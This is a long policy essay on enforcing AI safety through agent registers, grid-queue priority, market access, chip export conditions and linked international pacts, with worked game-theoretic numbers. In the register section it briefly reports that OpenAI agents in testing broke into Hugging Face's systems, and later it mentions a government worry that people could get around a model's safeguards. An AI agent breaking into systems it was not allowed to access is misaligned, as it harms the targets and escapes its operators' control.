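Several bodies are working on standards for AI agents. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes an ITU focus group on identity for people and AI agents, which began in July 2026 with the backing of 54 governments. The group passes its specifications to the ITU group that writes security standards, whose projects on AI agents grew from eight to 25 in a year. Those projects cover ways to identify, monitor and suspend agents. In the United States, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence has asked companies how existing identity standards could apply to agents.

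Nobody has settled who would run a register of agents. The ITU, the United Nations agency that keeps the radio register, is an obvious candidate, but its work on agents so far concerns specifications. Agents may not need a new central register, since companies could build identifiers on internet domain names, which are already unique. MCP's official registry does this for tools, and requires publishers to prove they control a domain before using a name based on it. A company that owned mapletravel.example could name all its agents without asking the ITU, though other companies would still have to decide which of those agents to trust.

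In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. According to Biometric Update, Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everybody for 18 days. The case involved the identities of people, not agents, but it shows that a company can have a strong commercial reason to know who is using its systems.

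A register could make good behaviour a condition of keeping an identifier. If it suspended agents after a serious incident, their owners would lose access to every shop and bank that checked the register. This linkage would be useful for agents that earn money by dealing with strangers. But it wouldn't stop an agent from breaking into a system, as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did, because a break-in doesn't require the target's permission. A suspended agent can also pose as a person, and an agent's name in the register doesn't show whether it will obey its instructions.

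### A place in line for electricity

AI developers compete for scarce connections to the electricity grid in Texas. By 2026, companies had asked to connect about 474 gigawatts of new demand, roughly 90% of it for data centres. The requests total more than five times the state's record demand of about 85 gigawatts, set in August 2023. Texas paused approvals in August 2026.

Data centres competing for grid capacity are much closer to the satellite case than chatbots are. If a power line has room for only one more data centre, the company whose request was accepted first can start building, while the other waits for a new line, perhaps for years.

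Applicants also join the queue with claims they may never use, as Tonga did in the satellite register. A company can request connections in several places and then build wherever it gets approval first. A 2025 Texas law set a minimum fee of $100,000 for studying a large request and required applicants to disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state. That fee is small compared with the possible gain. If a connection would be worth $50 million, paying $100,000 to request one is worthwhile whenever the chance of using it is above one in 500.

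In principle, Texas could reward safety by moving applicants up the queue for a grid connection if the AI developers using their data centres had passed independent tests. Suppose connecting a year earlier were worth $200 million to a developer. It would then accept up to $200 million in testing and other safety costs, far more than New York's daily penalty could induce it to spend. Texas could keep a rejected data centre off the grid without inspectors, simply by not connecting it, but it would need inspectors to check that the tests were done honestly and that the developer kept its promises after the power was on.

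Many applicants, though, are property companies that plan to rent space to AI developers. They may not know who their tenants will be, and the tenants could change after the connection. A condition on the building's owner would have to pass to every later tenant, and somebody would have to check what the tenants were running.

Priority in a grid queue also applies only to that grid. Governments respect foreign radio claims because signals cross borders, but a data centre in Dallas takes no electricity from Norway, so Norwegian officials have no reason to honour a place in the Texas queue. Neither do officials in Ohio, because the Texas grid is largely separate from the rest of the country's. If Texas made its conditions too demanding, developers could build elsewhere or produce their own power, as xAI did with gas turbines in Memphis. Grid priority could support a safety rule within a country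 that controls its grid, but it gives rival states nothing to offer each other.

### Keeping the unregistered out

A chatbot works without anything from the regulator. Suppose that selling one in a country is worth 50 points to a developer and that registering reduces that by 10. A registered developer gets 40, while one that sells without registering gets the full 50 if nobody stops it. Market access is therefore not self-enforcing in the strict sense, even though developers badly want it. They want the customers, and registration is only a condition the state sets for reaching them.

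If the state blocks unregistered developers with probability *p* before they earn anything, staying out is worth 50(1 − *p*). Registering is more profitable when *p* is above one in five, so the state doesn't have to block every unregistered developer. China can order local companies to suspend a service and can block foreign websites, so its filing requirement is hard for a commercial service to avoid. A state that neither monitors sellers nor blocks them has much less to offer in return for registration.

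Excluding a popular product also hurts the state's own people. Suppose hospitals and businesses would lose 30 points if a developer left, while registration would prevent only 5 points of harm. If the developer refuses to register, the state loses more by excluding it than by giving in, and the developer may guess this. The threat of exclusion works best against developers whose customers can easily switch to a registered product, and it may fail against the strongest developer, whose product is hardest to replace.

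If a developer publishes its model's weights, the numbers that contain what the model has learned, people can download them and run the model on their own machines. The state then can't easily keep the model out of the country, though it can still act against businesses that sell services based on those weights.

Market access also gives developers no incentive to comply for models they don't sell. China's filing system generally excludes internal research and systems for a company's own employees (Sabio, 2026, *What is China's AIGC Filing?*). The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing and had not yet been sold to customers. New York's law, however, covers developing and operating a model as well as deploying it, and it requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use. But a developer with a dangerous model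 it doesn't plan to sell has little reason beyond the law to provide those summaries.

### One registration, several markets

Registration is more attractive when it opens more than one market, as it does under mutual recognition. Suppose access to each of five countries' markets is worth 8 points to a small developer, and each registration costs 10. The developer would lose 2 points on every registration, so it stays out of all five. If the countries accept one another's registrations, it can register once for 10 points and get access worth 40, a net gain of 30.

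It also makes expulsion more serious. Losing a registration valid in only one country takes away at most 8 points of a developer's business, while losing one valid in five countries could take away all 40. The register can therefore require more safety work before developers decide that entry isn't worth it. Registration becomes more valuable as each new member adds another market, but this network effect lasts only if every member keeps turning away unregistered developers.

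Small versions of this already exist. California has to let companies reuse audits bought to meet substantially similar requirements, although Mondaq stresses that somebody has to check for gaps first. In New York, the office that receives incident reports may accept federal rules as an alternative standard, according to the law firm Davis Polk. In both cases the authority decides what counts as equivalent and can later reverse that decision.

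The idea is much less developed between countries. In September 2026, 22 leaders signed a call for common standards and mandatory testing of advanced models before release. Singapore's foreign minister then proposed a United Nations convention on AI safeguards. Biometric Update notes that such a convention would have to settle whether one country's evaluations would count in another. The United States and China didn't sign the leaders' call, and they would also find it hard to accept each other's registers as they stand. This is because a Chinese filing partly certifies that a service respects political limits on speech, which is little evidence of whether the model could help someone attack a power station.

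Mutual recognition also lets developers choose the easiest register. If one of the five countries offers a light review that takes away 3 points instead of 10, the small developer can register there and gain 37 points instead of 30. The other four countries then have to admit a product that met only the lenient country's requirements. Shipowners have long similarly registered their ships in countries with low taxes and light rules.

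The lenient country may gain from this. Suppose it attracts ten developers and charges each a fee of 1 point, and each developer's poorly reviewed model causes 3 points of harm, spread evenly across the five countries. The lenient country collects 10 points in fees and suffers 6 in harm, for a net gain of 4, while each of the others loses 6. If a second country cuts its requirements to win back some of the fees, the harm doesn't fall, and the strict registers may end up with few applicants.

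Members could agree on a minimum review and stop recognising any register that falls below it. They would then need to inspect one another's work, for example by retesting a few models from each register every year. Retesting one model in twenty would add only half a point to the average cost of a 10-point review, so most of the saving would remain. Excluding a member that failed would be harder, especially if it were home to a leading developer whose products the others wanted.

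## Do conditions on the supply of AI chips hold by themselves?

A state that wants to keep out an unregistered chatbot has to find and block it. Denying a developer advanced AI chips is easier, because very few companies can make them, and a developer that none of them will supply has to use worse chips. Governments can also tell the chip suppliers in their countries whom they may sell to and on what terms.

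### From the design to the rented chip

Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, and its American rival AMD design their chips but don't manufacture them. They send the designs to a fabricator, usually TSMC in Taiwan, which builds the circuits on silicon wafers. To do this, TSMC needs lithography scanners, which print tiny images onto the wafers. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced kind. Most finished chips go into data centres, whose owners use them or rent them out. A company that specialises in renting out AI chips is called a neocloud.

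A condition is harder to refuse when the buyer has fewer alternatives. If ASML attached one to its best machines, every fabricator that wanted them would have to accept it, whereas if a single neocloud attached one to its rentals, its customers could rent from another.

The United States claims authority over some chips that never enter its territory through its foreign direct product rule, which covers advanced chips made abroad with American technology. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that such a chip stays covered after someone builds it into a foreign server. The US government can therefore attach a condition to a chip that a Taiwanese factory makes and a Malaysian company installs.

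### What the buyer and the seller get

Buyers accept conditions because they want the chips. For *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) interviewed Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that sells Nvidia's products in Malaysia. Rudometkin complained that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance. But he said his company would readily adopt Nvidia's tracking tool if that helped its customers get approval. If the chips are worth 100 points more to a buyer than the best substitute, and the conditions reduce that advantage by 30, the buyer is still 70 points better off accepting them.

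A chip seller gains little from most conditions on supply, and refusing a buyer loses it revenue unless another buyer is waiting. In November 2026, after new American restrictions, the investment bank Jefferies forecast that Nvidia could lose $44 billion to $62 billion of data-centre revenue the following year. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, expected no effect on total revenue because the company's backlog of orders was so large. If Nvidia can make 100 chips and customers want 150, it can refuse customers who want 50 of them without losing any revenue. Once it can make 150, every refusal loses it a sale. A seller may therefore stop being willing to refuse buyers when the shortage ends.

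Competition between sellers makes conditions harder to keep. If Nvidia and AMD offered equally good chips at the same price, and only Nvidia imposed a 30-point condition, buyers would go to AMD. A government can prevent this by binding both companies, though it can't bind a Chinese seller such as Huawei.

The US government may want the sales too, since it collects a 25% tariff on some sales to China. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three unnamed people, that Jeffrey Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up approvals. Kessler oversees the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that is supposed to enforce the conditions.

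### Who does the enforcing?

Here are the five questions again, for a buyer that ignores the conditions after delivery and a seller that never applies them.

| | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| Does the breaker lose directly? | No, the chips work as well as before | No, it gains a sale |
| Even in secret? | No | No |
| More than complying costs? | Only if it needs more chips later and expects to get caught | Only if it expects a large enough penalty |
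| Even the strongest and the worst? | No | No |
| Would the rule hold without punishment by a state? | Only while the seller insists | Rarely |

A buyer that moves its chips to a forbidden country can use them there just as well. It loses something only if the supplier finds out and refuses its next order, or if a government punishes the buyer. So the supplier has to enforce the conditions, usually because a government makes it do so.

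Some conditions benefit the buyer. Nvidia's tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, also monitors the health of an operator's chips, so an operator might reasonably install it just to find faulty hardware. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make the tool compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States, and said the tool already covered more than 100,000 chips. But a smuggler would forgo the health monitoring to keep Nvidia from learning where its chips are.

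### What the United States has asked for

American policy has changed several times since January 2025. The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Measure | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | Chip sales worldwide, by tier of country | Published January 2025; withdrawn November 2026 |
| Validated end users | Buyers that the government vets in advance | General programme continues; data-centre version withdrawn November 2026 |
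| Gulf approvals | Chips for one company each in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | Granted November 2025, with conditions |
| H200 sales to China | An older Nvidia chip, for approved buyers | Case-by-case licences since January 2026; Nvidia stopped shipping in November |
| Remote-access rule | Data centres that rent computing power to Chinese and some other companies | Interim rule, from 19 November 2026 |
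| Chip Security Act | Tracking of exported chips | Not yet law |
| AI Overwatch Act | Sales of newer chips to China | Not yet law |
| Match Act | Sales of chipmaking machines to China | Not yet law |

The Biden administration's diffusion rule would have let close allies buy advanced chips fairly freely while limiting how many most other countries could get. In May 2025, about four months after the rule was issued, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce it. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the government never enforced the rule before formally withdrawing it.

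Under the validated end-user programme, the government vets a buyer once and then lets it receive approved goods without a separate licence each time. The rule of November 2026 ended the programme's version for data centres but created a similar privilege for American companies. Advanced chips now need a licence to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States and monthly reports identify the parties, the product and the quantity.

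The US government made individual bargains with buyers in the Gulf. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements. The remote-access rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world, so it should also limit how much computing power the two companies can rent to Chinese firms.

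President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026) lists the conditions that followed in January. Shipments to China couldn't exceed half the quantity that American customers bought for domestic use, the buyers had to screen their own customers, and an independent party in the United States had to test the chips.

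By May 2026 BIS had licensed more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China but recorded them as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, found that shipments were still minimal in July, although more buyers had licences. Sales then rose, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. In November it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

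The Chinese government seems to have been the main obstacle. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, pending its permission to enter the mainland. Beijing had restricted imports to encourage companies to use Chinese processors, so a buyer willing to meet every American condition might still not get its chips.

### Renting instead of buying

A Chinese company that couldn't buy the best chips could rent them in a third country. BIS had earlier advised that its rules didn't cover this, because the data centre sends the customer no chips, software or technology. Under the remote-access rule, a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Russia, Iran or about 20 other places. The threshold equals the maximum computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips.

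The rule also covers chips already installed in a data centre if the data centre later starts using them for such customers. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get a licence. Suppliers must ask who a data centre's customers are, and a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign that they must resolve before selling. These checks are similar to those banks make on their customers, and they rely on the honesty of companies that profit from the rentals.

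The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had urged Congress to pass a bill granting it this power, apparently because BIS thought it needed one. The firm also sees a split inside the government, since BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it.

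Congress may add more conditions. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports, citing unnamed people, that the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to attach the three bills in the table to the annual defence bill. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill. For at least 18 months, the AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation newer than the H200. The Match Act would have American officials negotiate with allies over chipmaking machines, then impose controls on the allies' companies directly. This would be a heavy burden for ASML, which expects to earn about 20% of its revenue in China this year.

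### Where did the chip go?

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a way to check whether exported chips have reached a forbidden country. One method measures how quickly a chip answers a message. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies to a computer in Kuala Lumpur within two milliseconds can be at most 200 kilometres away. Its owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make the signal travel faster. An accomplice near the computer could still answer in the chip's place, so each chip needs a secret key to prove its identity.

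Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not to identify which of two neighbouring data centres holds the chip.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Congressman Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing. Nvidia's 30 November announcement about its tool makes Foster's account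 more believable. It also suggests how much Nvidia's attitude depends on political pressure, since the company had offered the tool since 2025 but made it compulsory only when Congress was close to acting. Nvidia gave no start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the company hasn't said what happens to a neocloud that refuses.

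The earlier House version of the bill would have let the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including periodic inspections. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that inspections must be random or made at very short notice, because an operator that knows the date can move the evidence. Rehman, who has no legal training, also worries about the bill's long deadlines, such as the year it would give the department to introduce the first requirements.

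Nobody outside the smuggling networks knows how many chips have been diverted to banned buyers. American officials consider the risk of diversion higher than normal in the five countries that now need licences, and they have been investigating a Singapore-based company over possible breaches of export controls. Diversion makes the bargain worse even for honest buyers, because they must meet conditions that their competitors avoid.

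### An advantage that halves every year

Conditions also become harder to impose as substitutes improve. Suppose again that the supplied chips are worth 100 points more to the buyer than its substitute, but that this advantage halves every year. The burden of complying with the conditions stays at 30 points a year.

| Year | Advantage of the supplied chips | Cost of the conditions | Gain from accepting |
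|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| 2 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 3 | 25 | 30 | −5 |

The buyer accepts in the first two years and refuses in the third. If the advantage falls steadily instead of in yearly steps, it drops below 30 after about 21 months. Conditions that cost 60 would last about nine months, and conditions that cost 15 would last nearly three years. Because the advantage halves each year, doubling the cost shortens the arrangement by a year.

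The buyer may start breaking the conditions while it would still rather obey them than stop buying. Suppose the seller always discovers a breach at the end of the year and then sells the buyer nothing more, but can't punish it in any other way. A buyer that obeys for two years and then leaves gains 70 plus 20, or 90. One that cheats from the start gains 100 and then nothing. Its best plan is to obey in the first year and cheat in the second, which gains it 70 plus 50, or 120. The threat to stop selling therefore keeps this buyer honest for only one year, even though the seller discovers every breach. In practice the chips also keep working after the seller cuts off supply, which weakens the threat further.

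The seller can respond in the third year by easing the conditions until their burden falls below 25 points, or by offering better chips. The United States has limited the second option for China. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, the H200 was already two generations behind Nvidia's leading chips in November 2026. A buyer will put up with less to get older chips.

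It is hard to say how good the Chinese substitutes are. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article against the three bills, reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, but shipment counts don't measure performance. Chinese companies evidently still wanted the H200. Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* reports from the licensing records that Tencent alone had permission to buy 150,000 AI chips by May.

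Their government apparently objects to depending on a rival state, which the companies don't take into account. Suppose it sees the same advantage of 100 points and the same 30-point conditions, but subtracts another 60 points for that dependence. It gains 10 points by accepting in the first year. In the second year, when the advantage has halved, it loses 40, while the company would still gain 20. Blocking the chips also gives Huawei more customers, whose money can pay for better substitutes, so the advantage may then halve faster.

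### A model that stops overnight

Developers can also withhold access to the most capable AI models. Chips keep working after a dispute, but most customers use these models over the internet, so the developer can cut off their access within minutes.

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to shut foreign nationals out of two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied even to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees, and it led the company to turn both models off for everybody. Fable 5 stayed off for all users until 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies got Mythos 5 back in the last week of that period.

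The government feared that people could get around the safeguards and use the models for attacks. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method it had seen revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it was right, attackers would have lost very little from the suspension, while honest customers lost a product they had built into their work.

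To get the controls lifted, Anthropic worked with the government and trained new filters. According to CyberScoop, the company says these block the techniques in question 99.9% of the time but also flag more harmless programming requests. Anthropic also promised to let federal agencies test future models before release. A government that could stop sales thus obtained real safety work within three weeks, but only because it had the legal power to give the order and Anthropic obeyed.

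Anthropic had also set a condition that no state had ordered. Customers who wanted Fable 5 had to let the company keep their data for 30 days so that it could look for misuse, and Anthropic admitted that this hurt it with customers. So a seller sometimes imposes a safety condition without being ordered to, perhaps because a scandal over misuse would hurt it more. The condition can last as long as customers think the model is better than its competitors by enough to justify accepting the condition, but they can switch models much more easily than they can replace a data centre full of chips.

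### Will buyers look for a way out?

Critics of export conditions think these lead buyers to stop depending on American suppliers. In the Townhall article, a former member of Congress recalls voting in 1998 to put American commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building a supply chain without American parts and advertising their satellites as "ITAR-free", after the American regulations. He expects the same to happen with AI chips, and notes that customers are hard to win back once they have invested in another system.

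Defenders of the controls think that China will use whatever chips it can get against American interests. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) quotes Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren, the sponsors of the AI Overwatch Act, as wanting to "cut off the various pathways through which China accesses advanced chips". Defenders can also answer the satellite comparison by pointing out that several countries could already build satellites, whereas making advanced chips requires machines that very few companies sell. The Match Act targets those machines. Beijing also held up the H200 even when Washington allowed its sale, so looser controls evidently don't stop China from seeking independence.

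That last point is weaker than it looks, because the offer came after three years of American controls. China may have wanted independence all along, or it may have learned from the controls that it couldn't rely on American suppliers. The two sides also want different things from the conditions. A bargain that eventually drives China away may still be worth making if the aim is to keep it behind for a few years, but it is a poor start if the aim is to have every developer accept safety duties for decades. It is a particularly poor start because the published conditions mostly concern who gets the chips and where they are, so a buyer could meet them all without ever testing a model for dangerous behaviour.

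I think the objection is strongest for buyers in friendly countries, many of which had no plans to replace American technology. They have now seen the rules for chips change repeatedly, and seen two models disappear in an evening although their users had broken no condition. Suppose a Brazilian company gains 100 points a year by using American chips instead of a substitute, loses 30 by complying with the conditions, and would lose 300 if Washington suddenly cut off its supply. If it expects a 10% chance of a cutoff each year, the expected loss is 30, and it is still 40 points better off with American chips. If the chance rises to 25%, the expected loss is 75, and the company is 5 points better off with the substitute, even though the conditions haven't become stricter.

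## How much safety cost can a shared benefit support?

Buyers of AI chips would comply perfectly with export conditions that required almost nothing of them, so full compliance would not show that the conditions were a success, though officials would probably call them one. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, illustrate the problem with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cutting music budgets does harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras have lost three quarters of their rehearsals, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, overlooking the possibility that her own orchestras now play easier pieces.

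States choose their treaties too, and they rarely spend years negotiating duties they expect to break. A compliance rate therefore means little without a measure of the depth of cooperation, which is how far the parties depart from what they would have done anyway. Nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty, so Downs and colleagues suggest comparing its requirements with the situation at signing or with the earlier trend. By that measure SALT II, an arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, was shallow. It required cuts in missile launchers and bombers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50% to 70%.

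### Accidents and deliberate breaches

Downs and colleagues were criticising scholars who had found that states mostly keep their treaties even though hardly anyone punishes them for breaches. Two of these scholars, Chayes and Chayes, argue in *On Compliance* (1993) that most breaches come from unclear treaty language, a shortage of money or skill, and social or economic changes that governments can't control. If they are right, the parties should treat a breach as a shared problem, which they can address by settling disputes better, helping one another with money and expertise, and making their conduct easier to see.

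Some breaches of AI rules would fit this description. The EU's law is unclear about how serious an incident has to be before a developer must report it, and a small country that promises to test models may be unable to hire anyone who knows how.

But unclear wording can't explain everything. Japan and Italy each built a cruiser 20% larger than announced under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited the size of warships. In world trade, stricter rules came with better enforcement. Previously, a country that lost a trade dispute could veto the ruling. When states agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers and set up the World Trade Organization, they made rulings take effect unless every member objected. Downs and colleagues doubt that states would have accepted the deeper cuts without that change. This is a reasonable reading of the negotiations, though a single case can't prove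 it.

### Why a bigger promise needs a bigger punishment

A model of two countries' tariffs shows how enforcement limits the size of the cuts a treaty can require. Without a treaty, each country sets a tariff of 100%, the best rate for it given what the other does. A small cut does a country very little harm, because its tariff stays close to that rate, and the country gains from the other's cut. Larger cuts move it further from that rate, and in models like this one, doubling the cut roughly quadruples the gain from cheating but at most doubles the treaty's value.

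In the model, countries punish a cheat by suspending the treaty and returning to high tariffs, and the punishment must last long enough for the cheat to lose more than it gained. According to Downs and colleagues, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% needs a punishment of two periods. Longer punishments support deeper cuts, but even a permanent return to high tariffs supports a cut of at most 37.19%. The limit exists because the countries value each period at only 95% of the one before, so if the treaty ends forever, they lose the equivalent of 19 times one period's benefit (0.95/0.05). Different payoffs would change the percentages, but there would still be a limit to the cut that countries can sustain.

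States can sometimes cooperate more deeply without stronger enforcement if their reasons for cheating shrink. Downs and colleagues accept that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and punishment combined. If software made a safety test ten times cheaper, for example, developers would have much less reason to skip it. But a treaty's designers can't count on such changes arriving in time.

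### Buying safety with recognition

When suspending a treaty isn't enough of a threat, its members can put another benefit at risk. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, work out when this linkage succeeds. They start from the fact that cooperation on trade is easier to enforce than cooperation on climate. If Brazil raises tariffs on French goods, France can raise tariffs on Brazilian goods alone. But if France burned more coal to punish Brazil, it would harm every country, including itself.

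Suppose there are *N* equal countries. Each gains *b* from open trade with a partner, but only *c* if the two are in a trade war. Each can also contribute to a global public good, which benefits every country whether or not it contributes. A contributor gives up α, and every country, including the contributor, gains β. Each country is therefore better off by α − β if it doesn't contribute, but all are better off if all contribute than if none do.

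The countries can link the two issues in a pact. Members contribute to the public good and put tariffs on any country that doesn't. Outsiders retaliate with tariffs on the members, but trade freely with one another. If *k* of the other countries have joined, a country that joins too gets open trade with those *k* members and a trade war with the remaining *N* − 1 − *k*. If it stays out, it gets the reverse. Joining pays when

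(*b* − *c*)(2*k* − (*N* − 1)) > α − β.

The left side is largest when all the others have joined, so linkage can work only if (*b* − *c*)(*N* − 1) is greater than α − β. If it is smaller, the linked game is still a prisoner's dilemma. If it is greater, the pact is a coordination game in which either everyone joins or nobody does. The tipping point is

*k* = (*N* − 1)/2 + (α − β)/(2(*b* − *c*)).

To apply this to AI with invented numbers, suppose each of five countries could require its developers to test new models thoroughly. A country that does so loses 5 points but makes all five countries, including itself, safer by 2 points each, so its net loss is 3. The countries also issue safety certificates. A country gains *b* points from each partner that recognises its certificates and nothing from a partner that doesn't, so *c* is 0. Members of the pact recognise only one another's certificates,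 and outsiders do the same. The table shows a country's gain or loss from joining.

| Other countries in the pact | Recognition worth 3 per partner | Worth 1 | Worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −15 | −7 | −5 |
| 1 | −9 | −5 | −4 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| 3 | 3 | −1 | −2 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | −1 |

When recognition is worth 3 points per partner, the tipping point is 2.5, so a country gains by joining once three others have. When recognition is worth 1 point, the tipping point rises to 3.5, so a country gains only if all four others have joined. At 0.5 points the pact fails, because recognition by four partners is worth only 2 points and a country loses 3 points from the tests.

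By the same formula, the largest safety cost a pact could support is just under 12 points when recognition is worth 3 per partner, 4 when it is worth 1, and 2 when it is worth 0.5. A pact close to its limit is fragile. When recognition is worth 3, a duty that costs more than 6 points needs every country to take part, so one refusal would make the others want to leave.

More partners can make up for a weak benefit. With ten countries instead of five, recognition worth 0.5 points from each partner could support the 3-point duty, since nine partners would offer 4.5 points. But a country would join only if at least eight of the other nine did.

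Joining is risky even where the pact can work. Suppose a country thinks each of the other four has an even chance of joining. It would expect two to join and two to stay out, so it would have two partners on average either way. Joining would therefore leave it 3 points worse off on average because of the tests, however valuable recognition is.

Refusing to recognise certificates may also be a less credible threat than a tariff. In Barrett and Dannenberg's model, a tariff benefits the country that imposes it, so other countries have good reason to believe the threat. A country that refuses foreign certificates may protect its own developers, but it also keeps useful products from its hospitals and businesses. Some members might therefore quietly go on recognising an outsider's certificates, which would give the outsider less reason to join.

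### What if outsiders can't retaliate?

Linkage looks much more promising if outsiders can't retaliate against penalties. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) proposed that countries agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on imports from any country that doesn't join. He also proposed amending international trade law to allow these tariffs and forbid retaliation.

In one of his examples, the club requires a carbon price of $25 a tonne and all the other rich countries belong to it. Without tariffs, joining would leave the United States $8.2 billion a year worse off. With a 4% tariff on outsiders, it would be $44.1 billion better off. Much of that gain depends on the ban on retaliation, since the United States would gain $36.7 billion by taxing imports from countries that couldn't retaliate. Without that $36.7 billion, joining would be worth only $7.4 billion, and retaliation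 would reduce this further.

Barrett and Dannenberg think the ban isn't credible, because countries refrain from imposing tariffs only when they expect others to do the same. They show that allowing retaliation always makes linkage harder, and in some cases turns a pact that would have worked into a prisoner's dilemma. In the certificate example, if recognition is worth 3 points and outsiders kept recognising members' certificates while members refused outsiders' certificates, the tipping point would be 1 instead of 2.5. Nordhaus also used a computer search to find which countries would join. The search finds groupings that last, but it doesn't show how hard it would be for real governments to reach them.

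His simulations are still useful because they show what happens when a club demands too much. He divided the world into 15 regions and tried carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne, with tariffs from zero to 10%. No region joined without a tariff. At $25, the club achieved its target price even with low tariffs. At $100, some regions stayed out even when the tariff was 10%. With medium tariffs, the $100 target produced a lower average carbon price than the $50 target. Most regions preferred paying the tariffs to cutting emissions so steeply, and with so few members imposing tariffs, the penalty for staying out was small. A safety pact could fail in the same way if it began by requiring the most demanding tests available.

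### Red cards and black cards

Barrett and Dannenberg tested their model on 600 students at two German universities. The students played in groups of five, with 20 groups in each of six versions of the experiment. In every round, each student handed in a red card, which stood for contributing to the public good, or a black card, which stood for not contributing. Everyone then saw what the others had chosen. The instructions didn't mention trade or public goods.

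Each group first played five rounds of an unlinked game, in which players kept the benefits of trade whatever anyone did. The group then voted on whether to play the next five rounds with linkage, and repeated this vote three more times. The payoffs matched the first two columns of numbers in the table, with open trade worth 3 points per partner in the "high" groups and 1 point in the "low" groups.

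In the "unilateral" groups, a single vote for linkage imposed it on everybody, and all the students could then play either card. In the "multilateral" groups, linkage needed three votes out of five when the benefit was high and four when it was low. If it passed, those who had voted for it had to play red for the next five rounds, while the others could play either card. The payoffs in this table combine the groups that linked with those that didn't.

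| | Groups linking at the first vote | Groups linking at the last vote | Red cards in linked groups after the last vote | Average payoff after the last vote | Best possible payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High benefit, unilateral | 80% | 80% | 94% | 20.9 | 22 |
| High benefit, multilateral | 50% | 95% | 99% | 21.5 | 22 |
| Low benefit, unilateral | 100% | 75% | 72% | 11.8 | 14 |
| Low benefit, multilateral | 40% | 75% | 100% | 13.1 | 14 |

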